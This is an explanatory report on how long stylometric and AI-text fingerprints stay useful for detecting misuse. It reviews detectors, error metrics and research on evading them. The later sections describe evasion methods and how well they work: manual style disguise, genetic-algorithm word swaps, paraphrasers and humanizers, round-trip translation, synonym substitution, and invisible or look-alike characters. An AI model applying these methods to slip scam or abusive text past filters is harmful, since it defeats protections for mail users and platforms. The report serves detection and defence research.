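# How long AI fingerprints stay useful for detecting misuse once adversaries adapt

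## What is an AI fingerprint, and how is it used against misuse?

An AI fingerprint is a surface pattern in text or code that suggests an AI model produced it, such as an overused word, a punctuation habit, a standard layout, or a run of unusually predictable wording. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, leave many of these. Platforms, mail filters and security teams look for them in scams, propaganda, malware and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money), partly because machine-written abuse can arrive in volumes too large for staff to read. The technique grew out of stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, which scholars had already used for decades to work out who wrote a text.

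### From naming an author to spotting a machine

Stylometry's textbook case is the Federalist Papers, 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under one pen name in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison gave conflicting accounts of who wrote twelve of them. Average sentence length does not distinguish the two men's writing (Jeong and Rockova, 2025, *From Small to Large Language Models*). In 1963 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace instead counted function words, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, which depend little on the topic, so a writer uses them at a fairly steady rate whatever the subject. Using 70 such words, they attributed all twelve essays to Madison. Their evidence was weakest for two essays that contained few of the distinguishing words, an early sign that the method needs a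 sufficient amount of text.

Punctuation and sentence structure serve as features too, and so do character sequences, which stylometrists call n-grams. The phrase "the cat" contains the three-character sequences "the", "he " and "e c", and so on. Counting thousands of these picks up spelling, word endings and spacing all at once, and the counts hold up better than word counts when texts differ in genre or topic, according to research that Suddaby and Ross (2026), in *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?*, review. Suddaby and Ross conclude that Mary Shelley did write it. They also had to leave Percy Shelley's essays out of the comparison, because the essays looked so unlike his novels that including them made attribution less accurate. Even one person does not have one style. (Analysts apply the same approach to software, where the features are indentation, variable names and the structure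 of the program.)

Deciding whether a human or a machine wrote a text involves fewer options than picking one author out of ten, but each option covers many kinds of writing. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) argues that human prose has no single distribution, since a schoolchild in an exam and a lawyer drafting a contract write differently. It argues that AI prose has none either, since output varies with the model, its version, the instructions and any later editing.

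Some regularities survive this variety. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, computed 14 simple features for about 45,000 English texts by human writers and eight AI models, and trained a basic classifier on them. It told human and AI texts apart more than 90% of the time in almost every setting. The exception was the larger of the two OpenAI models tested, for which accuracy dropped to 79%. The most dependable features were lexical diversity (how many different words a text uses) and entropy (how evenly it spreads its use of them), and the AI texts scored higher on both. All eight models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the result may not carry over to the leading commercial systems.

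I would not lean hard on any one feature, though. *Can Humans Detect AI?*

 shows why. That 2026 paper lists low lexical diversity as a mark of AI text, on the ground that models reuse the same words within a response, which is the reverse of what Shan and colleagues measured. The two may define the feature differently or reflect different models. Either way, a defender who took the rule from one and applied it to the other's texts would have flagged the wrong pile.

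### Three kinds of detector

A detector is a program that scores how likely a text is to be AI-generated and flags it above a threshold. Many detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of labeled human and AI text. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company of that name builds its commercial detector. Staff collect human writing, generate AI text with current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, train on both, and retrain as users dispute verdicts. Much of the work is cleaning the data. In one public dataset, the human documents were all lowercase with stray spaces around the punctuation, so a classifier could have scored well by learning only the formatting. Classifiers depend on the examples in their training data, so they may be less reliable on text from an unfamiliar model or genre.

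Other detectors measure predictability and need no labeled examples. They run a text through a language model, which assigns each word a probability based on the words before it. Perplexity summarizes those probabilities. It is about 5 if the model typically gave the actual next word a one-in-five chance, and about 50 if the chance was one in fifty. Text written by language models tends to be predictable to them, so low perplexity counts as evidence of AI. Binoculars, a widely used detector of this type, compares the predictions of two related models. The choice of scoring model matters a great deal. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) found that on Kazakh text, Binoculars separated human from AI passages well with one pair of models and did no better than chance with another.

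People also write predictable, low-perplexity prose, especially in a second language. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 12%. Those detectors are old now, but low-perplexity text can still come from either a person or a model.

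Checklists are the third kind, and people can apply them by eye. The best known is Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, which volunteer editors compiled from real examples on the site. It warns that human writers produce the same patterns, since models learned from human text, including Wikipedia. It therefore advises editors to look for several signs together, according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors*. Classifiers can use such signs too. One detector in *Detecting the Machine* (2026) uses a classifier with more than 60 features, including the frequency of stock phrases such as "it is worth noting".

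### Detection rate, false positives and AUROC

Suppose a detector scores 100 human messages and 100 AI messages on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the human messages, 90 score below 0.5 and the other 10, perhaps form letters, score between 0.8 and 0.9. Of the AI messages, 80 score between 0.5 and 0.8 and 20 score above 0.9.

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags every AI message, a detection rate of 100%. It also flags 10 of the 100 human messages, a false-positive rate of 10%. That rate is far too high for most purposes, because a mail filter handling 100,000 human messages a day would flag 10,000 of them. To reduce it to 1%, the defender has to raise the threshold almost to 0.9, where only one human message exceeds it. This lowers the detection rate to 20%.

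AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random AI text scores above a random human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, the 20 top-scoring AI messages outscore all 100 human ones, and the other 80 outscore 90 each. That is 2,000 + 7,200 = 9,200 of the 10,000 possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.92. At a tolerable error rate, the detector still misses four in five AI messages, because the 1% rule depends on the few highest-scoring human texts, while the AUROC averages over all pairs.

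Real tests show the same gap. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, compared detectors on text straight from a model and on human text that a model had rewritten. The table lists some of their results alongside those of Ozaman and of Adam and colleagues.

| Detector and AI text | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-DetectGPT, Kazakh passages (Ozaman) | 0.849 | 9.8% |
| Binoculars, creative writing (Adam and colleagues) | 0.824 | 22.4% |
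| Fast-DetectGPT, AI-rewritten human text (Perrone and Romano) | 0.874 | 30.8% |
| Binoculars, essays (Adam and colleagues) | 0.835 | 41.9% |
| Binoculars, Kazakh passages (Ozaman) | 0.931 | 50.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, text straight from a model (Perrone and Romano) | 0.990 | 91.2% |

Fast-DetectGPT, another predictability-based detector, has a slightly higher AUROC on Kazakh passages than Binoculars has on essays, but it detects less than a quarter as many texts.

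In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages and matching AI versions from four models. Pangram, a commercial classifier, mislabeled almost none of the medium and long passages, whether human or AI, while an older open-source classifier wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of the human text, depending on genre. Jabarian and Imas recommend that an institution first choose the highest false-positive rate it can accept, a "policy cap", and then compare detectors at that cap. Only Pangram met a cap of 0.5% without losing its ability to detect AI text.

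A threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate on one body of writing may not do so on another. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set thresholds for nine detectors and checked them on human documents held back from the same two collections. The false-positive rates were 1.1% and 0.9%, close to the intended 1%. One of Ozaman's best classifiers ranked texts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998, but at its default threshold it flagged 7.6% of human passages, and 24.4% when Ozaman cut the passages to 50 words. This is distribution shift, a difference between the texts a detector learned from and those it judges. Small samples also add error. A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on 391 human passages can have a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.6%.

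The chance that AI wrote a flagged text depends on the detector's score and also on how common AI text is among the texts being checked, which the detector cannot determine from the text itself. As Schnell points out, a student essay labeled "98% AI-generated" therefore does not necessarily have a 98% chance of being written by AI.

### What defenders do with a flag

A social media platform can limit the reach of a flagged post, or look for other accounts that post in the same style and investigate them as a group. A mail filter adds the flag to other signals, such as the sender's address and the links, and quarantines the message if the combined score is high enough. A fraud team may hold a payment or phone the customer. Malware analysts can use fingerprints to connect samples of hostile code and judge how an attacker works. Only an AI provider can search its own records for the text and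 close the account that produced it.

Few of these teams need to know whether a model wrote a text, except to help them find scams or fake accounts. A phishing message that a person typed by hand is still phishing, and a shop owner who has a chatbot tidy up a payment reminder has done nothing wrong. Wikipedia's editors make the same distinction in their guide, which describes the signs of AI writing as "potential signs of a problem, not the problem itself" (quoted in Lit Hub's *Here's a handy guide to help you spot AI writing*). Since March 2026, English Wikipedia has barred editors from generating articles with language models but has let them use one to copyedit their own writing. A text that breaks this rule can therefore have a similar fingerprint to one that follows it.

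Detecting AI-written text requires defining what counts as AI-written. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) recommends building detectors for particular uses, because a detector meant to catch any AI involvement and one meant to catch mostly machine-written text have to label the same document differently. A broad definition can also produce more false positives. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), two commercial detectors rarely flagged essays from before ChatGPT as AI, but the false-positive rate for one of them rose about tenfold when "mixed" and less confident verdicts were also counted.

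### What it means for a fingerprint to fail

A fingerprint has failed when its detection rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, usually 1% in this report, falls too low for its flags to guide action, even if some signal remains. How low is too low depends on the use. Catching 20% of scams may still help a mail filter that weighs many other signals, but it is useless to a reviewer who treats unflagged messages as safe.

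The obvious way to evade detection is to disguise AI text, which takes little effort to start. A writer on McGill University's website describes changing sentence length and punctuation just to avoid a false accusation of using AI, and a scammer can make the same changes to hide misuse. In the numerical example, disguise lowers the scores of the AI messages until they fall within the range of the human ones.

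New models can have the same effect even when nobody is trying to evade detection. Binoculars caught 93.5% of the text that Perrone and Romano generated with four small open-weight models. In tests by Adam and colleagues, it caught 1.8% of paper reviews and 1.2% of product reviews generated by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. The genres and scoring models differed, so newer generators do not explain the whole drop, but Adam and colleagues attribute it largely to detectors' reliance on older models.

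Legitimate AI use also makes scams harder to detect, because it raises honest senders' scores. Suppose 20 of the 100 honest senders start using an assistant to write their messages, and those messages score as other AI-written ones do. Four of them would score above 0.9, as do the 20 scams that the detector used to catch. A model did write those four messages, but a defender looking for scams has to count them as wrong flags. To keep wrong flags to one in a hundred, the defender would have to raise the threshold again and would probably miss most of those 20 scams, even though no scammer has changed anything.

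## What happened when people disguised their writing style from stylometric classifiers?

Most classic work in stylometry concerns writers who were not trying to defeat it. Hamilton and Madison, for example, hid their names but had no reason to think that a statistician would one day count their prepositions. Someone who expects an analysis, such as a whistleblower or a forger, can write differently on purpose. Researchers use the term authorship obfuscation for changing a text's style, while keeping its meaning, so that a stylometric classifier misattributes it. They have run experiments on it since at least 2009, so there is a fairly long record of how it affects stylistic evidence.

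Most of this literature treats the classifier as a threat to people with good reasons to hide, such as activists and journalists' sources. With AI-written scams, the person hiding is the threat, but much of the technical problem is the same.

### An hour's work by amateurs

For *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques* (2009), Brennan and Greenstadt recruited 15 people with no background in stylometry. Each person supplied about 5,000 words of their own formal writing, such as school essays and work reports, to train the classifiers. Each then wrote two new 500-word passages. For the first, they described their neighborhood while trying to hide their own style, with no advice on how to do it. For the second, they read a 2,500-word extract from Cormac McCarthy's *The Road* and narrated their own day in his style. They spent roughly 30 to 40 minutes on the disguises.

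Brennan and Greenstadt tested three classifiers. The first compared word lengths, letters and punctuation. The second fed a handful of measures, such as sentence length and readability, into a small neural network. The third compared writers' choices among synonyms. With two to five candidate authors, they identified the author of ordinary writing 95%, 78.5% and 92% of the time on average, respectively. On the disguised passages, all three did about as well as guessing. On the imitations, they did worse than guessing. They named the true author less than 5% of the time and attributed 68% to 91% of the passages to McCarthy, depending on the classifier.

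That experiment was small, with fifteen people tested mostly in groups of two to five. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt ran a larger one for *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012) through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of the hundred people who sent in work, the researchers kept the 45 who had followed the instructions. Participants each supplied at least 6,500 words and did the same two writing tasks, all in about an hour and for no more than five dollars. The researchers also used a stronger classifier, a support vector machine (a standard method that looks for the boundary that best separates one author's texts from another's), with 557 features. They tested it on groups of 5 to 40 candidates, drawing 1,000 random groups at each size.

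Brennan and colleagues' main finding was that accuracy fell from over 95% to chance, although the support vector machine stayed above chance on the disguised passages, but not by enough to rely on. It also mistook imitations of McCarthy for his own writing only about half as often as the other two classifiers did, and no classifier did so more than 67% of the time. A classifier that measures hundreds of features seems harder to fool than one that measures nine, especially when the writer doesn't know what it measures. Still, the researchers advised against relying on stylometry in sensitive cases unless the chance of disguise is negligible.

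Participants told the researchers that they had hidden their style by "dumbing down", and feature counts showed that they used shorter sentences and words with fewer syllables in both tasks. Without guidance, amateurs disguised their writing in much the same way, which later gave defenders a pattern to look for.

In the 2012 study, Brennan and colleagues also tried disguising passages automatically by translating them out of English and back, but this did little. The synonym-based classifier scored 84.5% on the originals, 84.8% after a round trip through Japanese, and 75% after a trip through German and then Japanese. The two other classifiers started at about 65% and fell to between 44% and 59% after a single round trip with Google Translate. Translation also damaged the prose. A line from *The Road* about the things you put into your head came back beginning "You are dead, that there always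 is set". The researchers concluded that machine translation was not a workable disguise.

### The missing control group

Both experiments compared a disguised essay with a person's earlier writing, which differed in topic as well as style. The baseline accuracy came from cross-validation, which means training on most of the old samples and testing on the rest. If someone submits five essays about nursing, a sixth is easy to attribute to them. An essay about a neighborhood lacks those topic clues, so accuracy would have dropped even if the writer had not disguised their style. Without a control group that wrote the same essay undisguised, nobody could tell how much of the drop was due to topic.

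Wang, Juola and Riddell (2022) added a control group in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, whose journal version came out in August 2026. They first reran the original data and got nearly the same results, including 83% accuracy for the support vector machine on undisguised text with all 45 candidates. Then they recruited new participants on Mechanical Turk in 2019 and asked everyone to write the neighborhood essay. They randomly assigned 21 people to receive no further instruction, 27 to hide their style and 17 to imitate McCarthy.

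In the replication, a standard classifier choosing among ten candidates named the right author about 40% of the time for the control group and about 20% of the time for people who disguised their style, whether freely or by imitating McCarthy. Guessing would give 10%. Halving the classifier's accuracy is a worthwhile gain for someone who fears exposure, but the drop is much smaller than the original study's, which went from over 95% to chance. Probably a good part of that original drop came from asking people to write about something new. The replication's figures are imprecise because the sample was small, particularly the group of 17 imitators. Imitation reduced the main classifier's accuracy more than free disguise did in the original study, but less in the replication. Wang and colleagues suspect that people vary in their ability to disguise their style, or that it is easier to keep up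 McCarthy's voice while narrating a day than while describing a street.

They also retested round-trip translation by running the control group's essays through Google Translate. This time it worked about as well as imitation, though their summary ranks it slightly below both manual methods. Japanese was the most useful intermediate language. The translations mostly preserved meaning, but they sometimes preserved spelling mistakes too, and a habitual misspelling can identify a person. One writer's "optomistic" came back from German intact. Google had moved from statistical to neural translation in 2016, and the disguise became competitive because this general-purpose tool improved, without anyone refining the disguise itself. Estimates of how long a style marker lasts have to allow for unexpected improvements like this.

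### Disguise as a search

Few people will spend an hour disguising each thousand words, so researchers tried to automate the work. A program can make small edits, such as swapping a synonym or splitting a sentence, and search the resulting documents for one that keeps the original meaning but no longer looks like its author's work. If one exists, it may take only a few edits to reach. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2006 calculation that 14 changes per 1,000 words would shift the Federalist attribution from Madison to Hamilton, although that work altered the numbers going into the classifier and never produced a readable text.

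The simplest programs apply fixed rules instead of searching. PAN, a series of public competitions in text forensics, ran an author-masking task from 2016 to 2018. In *Overview of the Author Obfuscation Task at PAN 2018*, Potthast, Schremmer and colleagues (2018) tested all seven entries against 44 authorship verifiers, programs that judge whether the same person wrote two texts. Entries earned points for each correct "same author" verdict they reversed, with more points if the verifier was good or the case was clear. The best program, which simplified sentences by rule, scored 474 out of a possible 1,093, or 43%. On average, it reversed about 45% of each verifier's correct "same author" verdicts. None of the verifiers had been prepared for disguised text.

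A human assessor then read samples of the output and judged that the safest program's texts were readable but no longer said the same thing as the originals. The program with the best marks for text quality had hardly changed anything, and it scored 108 points. Potthast and colleagues sorted all the programs into those that were somewhat safe but mangled the text and those that kept the text but offered little protection.

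Mutant-X (2019) disguises a document with a genetic algorithm. It makes many copies, replaces a few randomly chosen words in each with words that occur in similar contexts, and uses an authorship classifier to measure how strongly each copy still points to the true author. It keeps the copies that best hide the author and preserve the meaning, mutates those again, and repeats. *Effective writing style imitation via combinatorial paraphrasing* (2019) points out that Mutant-X needs to query the classifier throughout this process. Someone hiding from an unknown analyst is unlikely to have that access. Mutant-X also stops as soon as its own classifier names the wrong author, so other classifiers may still identify the right one. *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (2021) therefore continued the search after the first success to try to fool more classifiers.

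Other programs edit a text to increase its distance from the author's known writing, without targeting a particular classifier. In 2019, a group including Janek Bevendorff and Potthast published a heuristic search of this type, which uses rules of thumb to choose word changes that look promising instead of trying them all. In 2020, Bevendorff, Wenzel and colleagues presented new algorithms for both disguising and verifying authorship in the same paper.

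*Adversarial Stylometry in the Wild* (Emmery, Kádár and Chrupała, 2021) tested how well a disguise works against a classifier the writer has never seen. The classifier's task was to guess whether a man or a woman had written a batch of tweets. This is author profiling, which is easier to disrupt than identification because there are only two answers. A program trained a stand-in classifier and deleted words one at a time to find which ones the stand-in relied on most. It then replaced those words with suggestions from a language model and kept the replacements that weakened the stand-in's guess. The real target was built differently, trained on separate tweets, and not used until the final test.

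Before the disguise, the target was right 94% of the time. Afterwards it was right 42% of the time, below the 55% that always guessing the commoner answer would give. That result depended heavily on two conditions:

| What the program had to work with | Target's accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No disguise | 94% |
| Stand-in trained on similar tweets, replacements checked for grammar and meaning | 89% |
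| Stand-in trained on a poorly matched set of tweets, no checks | 79% |
| Stand-in trained on similar tweets, no checks | 42% |
| Stand-in trained on the target's own data, no checks | 8.5% |

The second row matters most for people who need their writing to make sense. Nearly all the protection disappeared once the program had to preserve grammar and meaning. Without those checks, it turned "i need another job asap" into "i need another guy man". The last row overstates the protection, since a two-way classifier that is wrong more than 90% of the time is nearly as informative as one that is right, because its answers can be reversed. When six human readers were asked whether texts had been tampered with, they recognized about 62% of those altered by the method that produced the 42% figure.

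### The disguise leaves marks of its own

Sometimes a defender only needs to know that a writer has disguised their style, because an analyst can then treat the attribution with caution or send the text to a classifier built for altered writing.

In 2012 Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt showed that ordinary stylometric features could detect passages that people had disguised by hand, which fits the earlier finding that amateurs all use short words and short sentences when disguising their writing. The same features do poorly on text disguised by software. In *A Girl Has A Name* (2020), Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan tested a detector using those features on text from three obfuscators (Mutant-X and two PAN entries) and got F1 scores of 0.49 on formal essays and 0.52 on blog posts. F1 combines the share of disguised texts that the detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and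 a perfect score is 1.

Mahmood and colleagues' own approach measured how predictable a text is to a language model, because programs that swap words with little regard for context produce less predictable text than people normally write. They scored every word with one of several language models, turned the scores into features and tried 160 combinations of model, feature type and classifier. The best combination for each of four datasets reached an F1 of 0.87 on average. Blog posts were harder than formal essays, presumably because blogs are less predictable to begin with. On the blog posts, the best detector found 71% of disguised texts, and 85% of the texts it flagged were disguised. With 1,900 undisguised posts in the test, this implies a false-positive rate of just under 2%, which is respectable compared with the AI-text detectors described earlier.

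Texts that had fooled an authorship classifier were easier to detect as obfuscated than texts that had merely been run through an obfuscator, since fooling the classifier requires damaging the text more. The three obfuscators also differed greatly in how detectable their output was. On the formal essays, the detector's average error rate was 72% for Mutant-X, so it missed most of that program's output, but only 7% for the rule-based simplifier that had topped the PAN safety ranking. Of the two PAN entries, the one that hid authorship slightly better was much worse at hiding that the text had been altered.

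The detector had two advantages in these tests. Mahmood and colleagues trained and tested it on output from the same three programs, and they picked the best of 160 designs after seeing the results. A real analyst would have to choose a design in advance.

### Training on disguised text

The other response to disguised writing is to train the classifier on it. Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, using 100 posts from each of 15 bloggers, 80 for training and 20 for testing. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. They ran posts through Mutant-X and the PAN simplifier, then trained the same kind of classifier on different mixtures of original and disguised text. The table gives its accuracy on each type of post.

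| Classifier trained on | Original posts | Simplifier's output | Mutant-X's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original posts only | 76.7% | 50.7% | 44.3% |
| Simplifier's output | 57.3% | 68.6% | 57.3% |
| Mutant-X's output | 72.0% | 48.5% | 75.7% |
| Both disguises | 68.3% | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Both disguises and originals | 66.3% | 61.2% | 68.8% |

The simplifier lowers a classifier's accuracy by 26 points and Mutant-X lowers it by 32 if the classifier wasn't trained on disguised text. Training on text disguised by the same tool recovers nearly all of the loss against Mutant-X, with accuracy reaching 75.7%, compared with 76.7% on undisguised text. Against the simplifier, it recovers about two-thirds of the loss. Zhai and colleagues summarize the drop as 20 to 30 points before such training and 5 to 10 after. They think the simplifier is harder to undo because it changes more of the text.

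Training on both disguised and undisguised posts is the practical choice when nobody knows whether a given post is disguised, but it lowers accuracy on undisguised posts. In the same table, the classifier trained this way scores 66.3% on them, ten points below one trained only on undisguised posts.

The other drawback is that training on one kind of disguise may not help against kinds the defender has not seen. A classifier trained on the simplifier's output improved by 13 points on Mutant-X, so some of the benefit carried over. But one trained on Mutant-X scored 48.5% on simplified posts, slightly worse than the 50.7% from no special training. Zhai and colleagues conclude that an analyst who guesses the wrong obfuscator is still no worse off, which is true on average but not in this case. They do say that retraining will be of limited use if obfuscators keep adopting methods that the defender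 has no samples of.

It also helped that the true author in the experiment was always one of 15 known people, each with 80 posts on file.

### When a language model does the rewriting

These programs mostly replaced words one at a time or applied fixed rules, and Mahmood's detector picked up the clumsiness that resulted. A language model can rewrite the whole sentence. Wang and colleagues had suggested early language models as the natural successor to round-trip translation, but warned that a whistleblower must be able to run the tool offline, because whoever runs an online service can see both the text and where it came from.

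*JAMDEC* (2024) disguises an author's style with small language models and needs no training on the author's earlier work. It steers the model as it chooses each word, using two older techniques. Constrained decoding makes the model include certain words, which helps preserve the content. Diverse beam search develops several continuations at once and penalizes them for resembling one another, so there are different versions to choose from. The method still involves a search, but over whole sentences that a language model already considers plausible.

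Having a model rewrite a text to hide the author's style ought to weaken any detector that looks for rough, unpredictable wording. But the rewritten text tends to carry the model's habits, so it may look as if a chatbot wrote it. An AI-text detector could therefore flag an anonymous complaint from a frightened employee who used a model to hide their identity.

Impersonating someone is harder than hiding, because an impersonator has to match one person on many habits at once, while a writer who is hiding can change their style in any way. Neither the prompter nor the model would think to list most of those habits, and telling a language model to write like a particular person does not defeat authorship verification. The 2012 experiment suggested this difficulty, since amateurs had much more trouble passing as McCarthy against the 557-feature classifier. Hiding can also fail, because frontier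 models can sometimes identify an author even after the text is paraphrased.

### One person's habits and a model's

One difference between an AI fingerprint and a personal style is that defenders can collect much more text to measure the fingerprint. Suppose a writer uses some function word ten times per thousand words. A 6,500-word sample, the amount that the 2012 participants gave, should contain about 65 uses. If the uses fall independently, chance alone will move that count by about 8 either way, an error of 12%. A defender who can prompt the model can collect ten million words of its output, which at the same rate should contain 100,000 uses, give or take about 316, an error of 0.3%. Nobody will know a private person's habits that precisely, and the defender can repeat the measurement whenever a new model comes out.

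The message under examination is still short, though. A 100-word scam should contain that word once, but it may easily contain it twice or not at all, however well the defender knows the model. A thousand scams from one operation provide 100,000 words to examine, although near-copies of a single template provide little more evidence than one message. Stylistic evidence should therefore hold up better against a scam operation that sends thousands of messages than against a whistleblower who publishes one letter.

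The two kinds of writer also have different goals. A person hiding their identity can write like anyone else, while someone disguising AI text has to make it resemble human writing, which is a broad target because people write in so many ways. Crude word swaps gave away older obfuscators by making human prose unusually unpredictable, but that side effect may even help disguise AI text. Machine prose usually starts out more predictable than human prose, so the first swaps would move it toward the human range, and only further swaps would move it past.

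Scammers also have less need than whistleblowers to preserve meaning when they disguise their writing. A whistleblower has to keep the facts intact, and in the tweet experiment that kind of restriction brought the target classifier's accuracy from 42% back up to 89%. A scammer can say something slightly different in every message as long as the reader clicks. The text still has to be believable, which would have ruled out much of what the PAN entries produced, but a modern language model can paraphrase fluently. Rewriting AI text to pass as human uses the same methods as disguising a person's style.

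The finding about retraining carries over most directly. An operation that sends every message through one rewriting tool swaps one consistent set of habits for another, and a classifier can learn the new set from fairly few examples. Mahmood and colleagues trained their blog detector on 292 disguised posts. But the defender has to obtain those examples and recognize them as disguised, and by then the operation may have changed tools. Retraining on the last tool may not help against the next one, as the 48.5% in Zhai's table shows, and the retrained classifier will meanwhile misclassify more honest writers.

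## How well does automated rewriting hide AI-generated text?

A single automatic rewrite of AI text can leave a detector's detection rate almost unchanged or cut it nearly to zero. The effect seems to depend mostly on whether the rewriter was designed to beat detectors and whether the detector had already been trained on text like the rewriter's output. The tools range from general paraphrasers, which only reword text, to humanizers, which rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human. Companies sell humanizers as websites, mainly to students and to marketers who post AI-written articles in bulk, but scammers could subscribe too.

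### Why rewriting works

Detectors that measure predictability treat low perplexity as a sign of AI, so using less probable words moves the score toward the human range, even if the meaning stays the same. In an example from *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025), a small open-weight model's Reddit comment about a television series had a perplexity of 19. A comment on the same subject by a model trained to evade a detector had a perplexity of 67. A rewrite in the style of a human commenter, with a "lol" and almost no punctuation, reached 139.

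Rewriting can defeat trained classifiers by replacing the patterns they learned from their training examples, such as frequent words and sentence structures, with patterns those examples lacked. But the rewriter is usually a language model too, so it adds patterns of its own, and some detectors recognize them.

### The 2023 paraphraser, then and now

In the best-known demonstration, from March 2023, Krishna, Song and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model to paraphrase whole paragraphs (*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*). They trained it on 6.3 million pairs drawn from different English translations of the same foreign novels, because two translations of the same page are natural paraphrases of each other.

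"Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense" tested detectors before and after paraphrasing, with each set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written text. DetectGPT, the predecessor of Fast-DetectGPT, caught 70.3% of the text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The lightest paraphrase cut that to 28.7% and the heaviest to 4.6%. The paraphrases mostly kept the original meaning. On an automatic similarity measure, 88% to 99% of them were closer to their originals than two human translations of a passage typically are to each other.

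"Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense" (Krishna et al., 2023) tested several detectors that hardly worked even before the text was paraphrased, though people often cite it as the point when paraphrasing broke AI detection. OpenAI's own classifier caught 21.6% of the original GPT-2 text, and the 2023 version of GPTZero caught 13.9%. DetectGPT caught none of the text from the newer GPT-3.5, so Krishna and colleagues had to raise its false-positive rate to 20% to measure any effect of paraphrasing. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. The paper also proposed a defense in which an AI provider searches its stored outputs for text with the same meaning as the suspect text.

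The same paraphraser is much less effective against newer detectors. In October 2026 Shill and Nandi retested it for *Attacking Only Half the Data* on 720 AI documents and 1,440 human ones from RAID, a public collection with text from 11 generators. They set each detector to flag 1% of untouched human documents. The first seven detectors in the table measure some form of text predictability, and three of those are Fast-DetectGPT with different scoring models. RADAR and the RoBERTa classifier were trained on labeled examples.

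| Detector | AUROC, untouched | AUROC, paraphrased | Caught, untouched | Caught, paraphrased | Caught, synonyms swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 74% | 68% | 30% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.828 | 0.913 | 69% | 59% | 22% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 0.763 | 0.907 | 58% | 53% | 23% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 0.725 | 0.849 | 38% | 26% | 11% |
| Lastde | 0.840 | 0.814 | 41% | 18% | 9% |
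| Log-likelihood | 0.752 | 0.693 | 21% | 6% | 9% |
| Log-rank | 0.771 | 0.708 | 23% | 7% | 9% |
| RADAR | 0.874 | 0.857 | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.724 | 0.814 | 23% | 19% | 17% |

Paraphrasing raised the AUROC of five of the nine detectors, yet all nine caught fewer AI texts. This is possible because the paraphraser made the AI texts' scores more alike. Suppose half the AI texts score far above every human text and the other half score among the human texts. A paraphraser that gives them all middling scores lifts the lower half above most human texts, which raises the AUROC, but drops some of the upper half below the detection threshold. Binoculars' detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval about 1 to 13), so the effect is probably real but may be small.

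Shill and Nandi conclude that paraphrasing no longer evades detectors unless someone has built the paraphraser for evasion. Their results on their second collection, DetectRL, make me doubt that this holds for every kind of casual rewriting. The 2023 paraphraser hid text even less well on that collection, and five of the nine detectors caught more AI text after paraphrasing than before. But translating the text into another language and back, a step not designed to fool detectors, cut the share that Binoculars caught from 73% to 9%, and the other six predictability detectors caught 7% or less. RADAR still caught 43%, but it also flagged 37% of human documents translated the same way.

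Results also depend heavily on which models generated the text. Binoculars separated ChatGPT text from human text perfectly but did worse than chance on one older model, a larger difference than any of the rewriting methods caused. Both collections date from 2024 and contain only English, so the exact percentages may not hold for current models or other languages.

### Swapped words and swapped characters

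Synonym substitution lowered the detection rate more than paraphrasing did for five of the seven predictability detectors, and cut the rate for Binoculars to 30%. The exceptions were log-likelihood and log-rank, which each caught 9% of AI text after substitution, compared with 6% and 7% after paraphrasing. Substitution replaced about a fifth of the words in a typical document and preserved meaning better than paraphrasing, with a similarity score of 0.92 against 0.87. It reduced the predictability of AI text the most, because the words in that text were more predictable to begin with. Human text also became less predictable, but its Binoculars score shifted less than half as far.

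Rewriting lowered the AUROC of the two trained classifiers by only 0.008 and 0.028. I think this is weak evidence of robustness, because they caught less than a quarter of the unaltered AI text to begin with, and RADAR's detection rate still dropped from 24% to 16%. On the second collection, which swaps words by a different method, RADAR dropped from 41% to 28% and the RoBERTa classifier from 17% to 2%. Both classifiers are also old, and the test did not include the commercial ones.

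Character-level edits are cruder. They add invisible characters or replace letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, which changes the detector's input while the page looks the same to a reader. Invisible characters cut the share of AI documents that the RoBERTa classifier caught to zero, but raised the log-likelihood detector's share from 21% to 95%.

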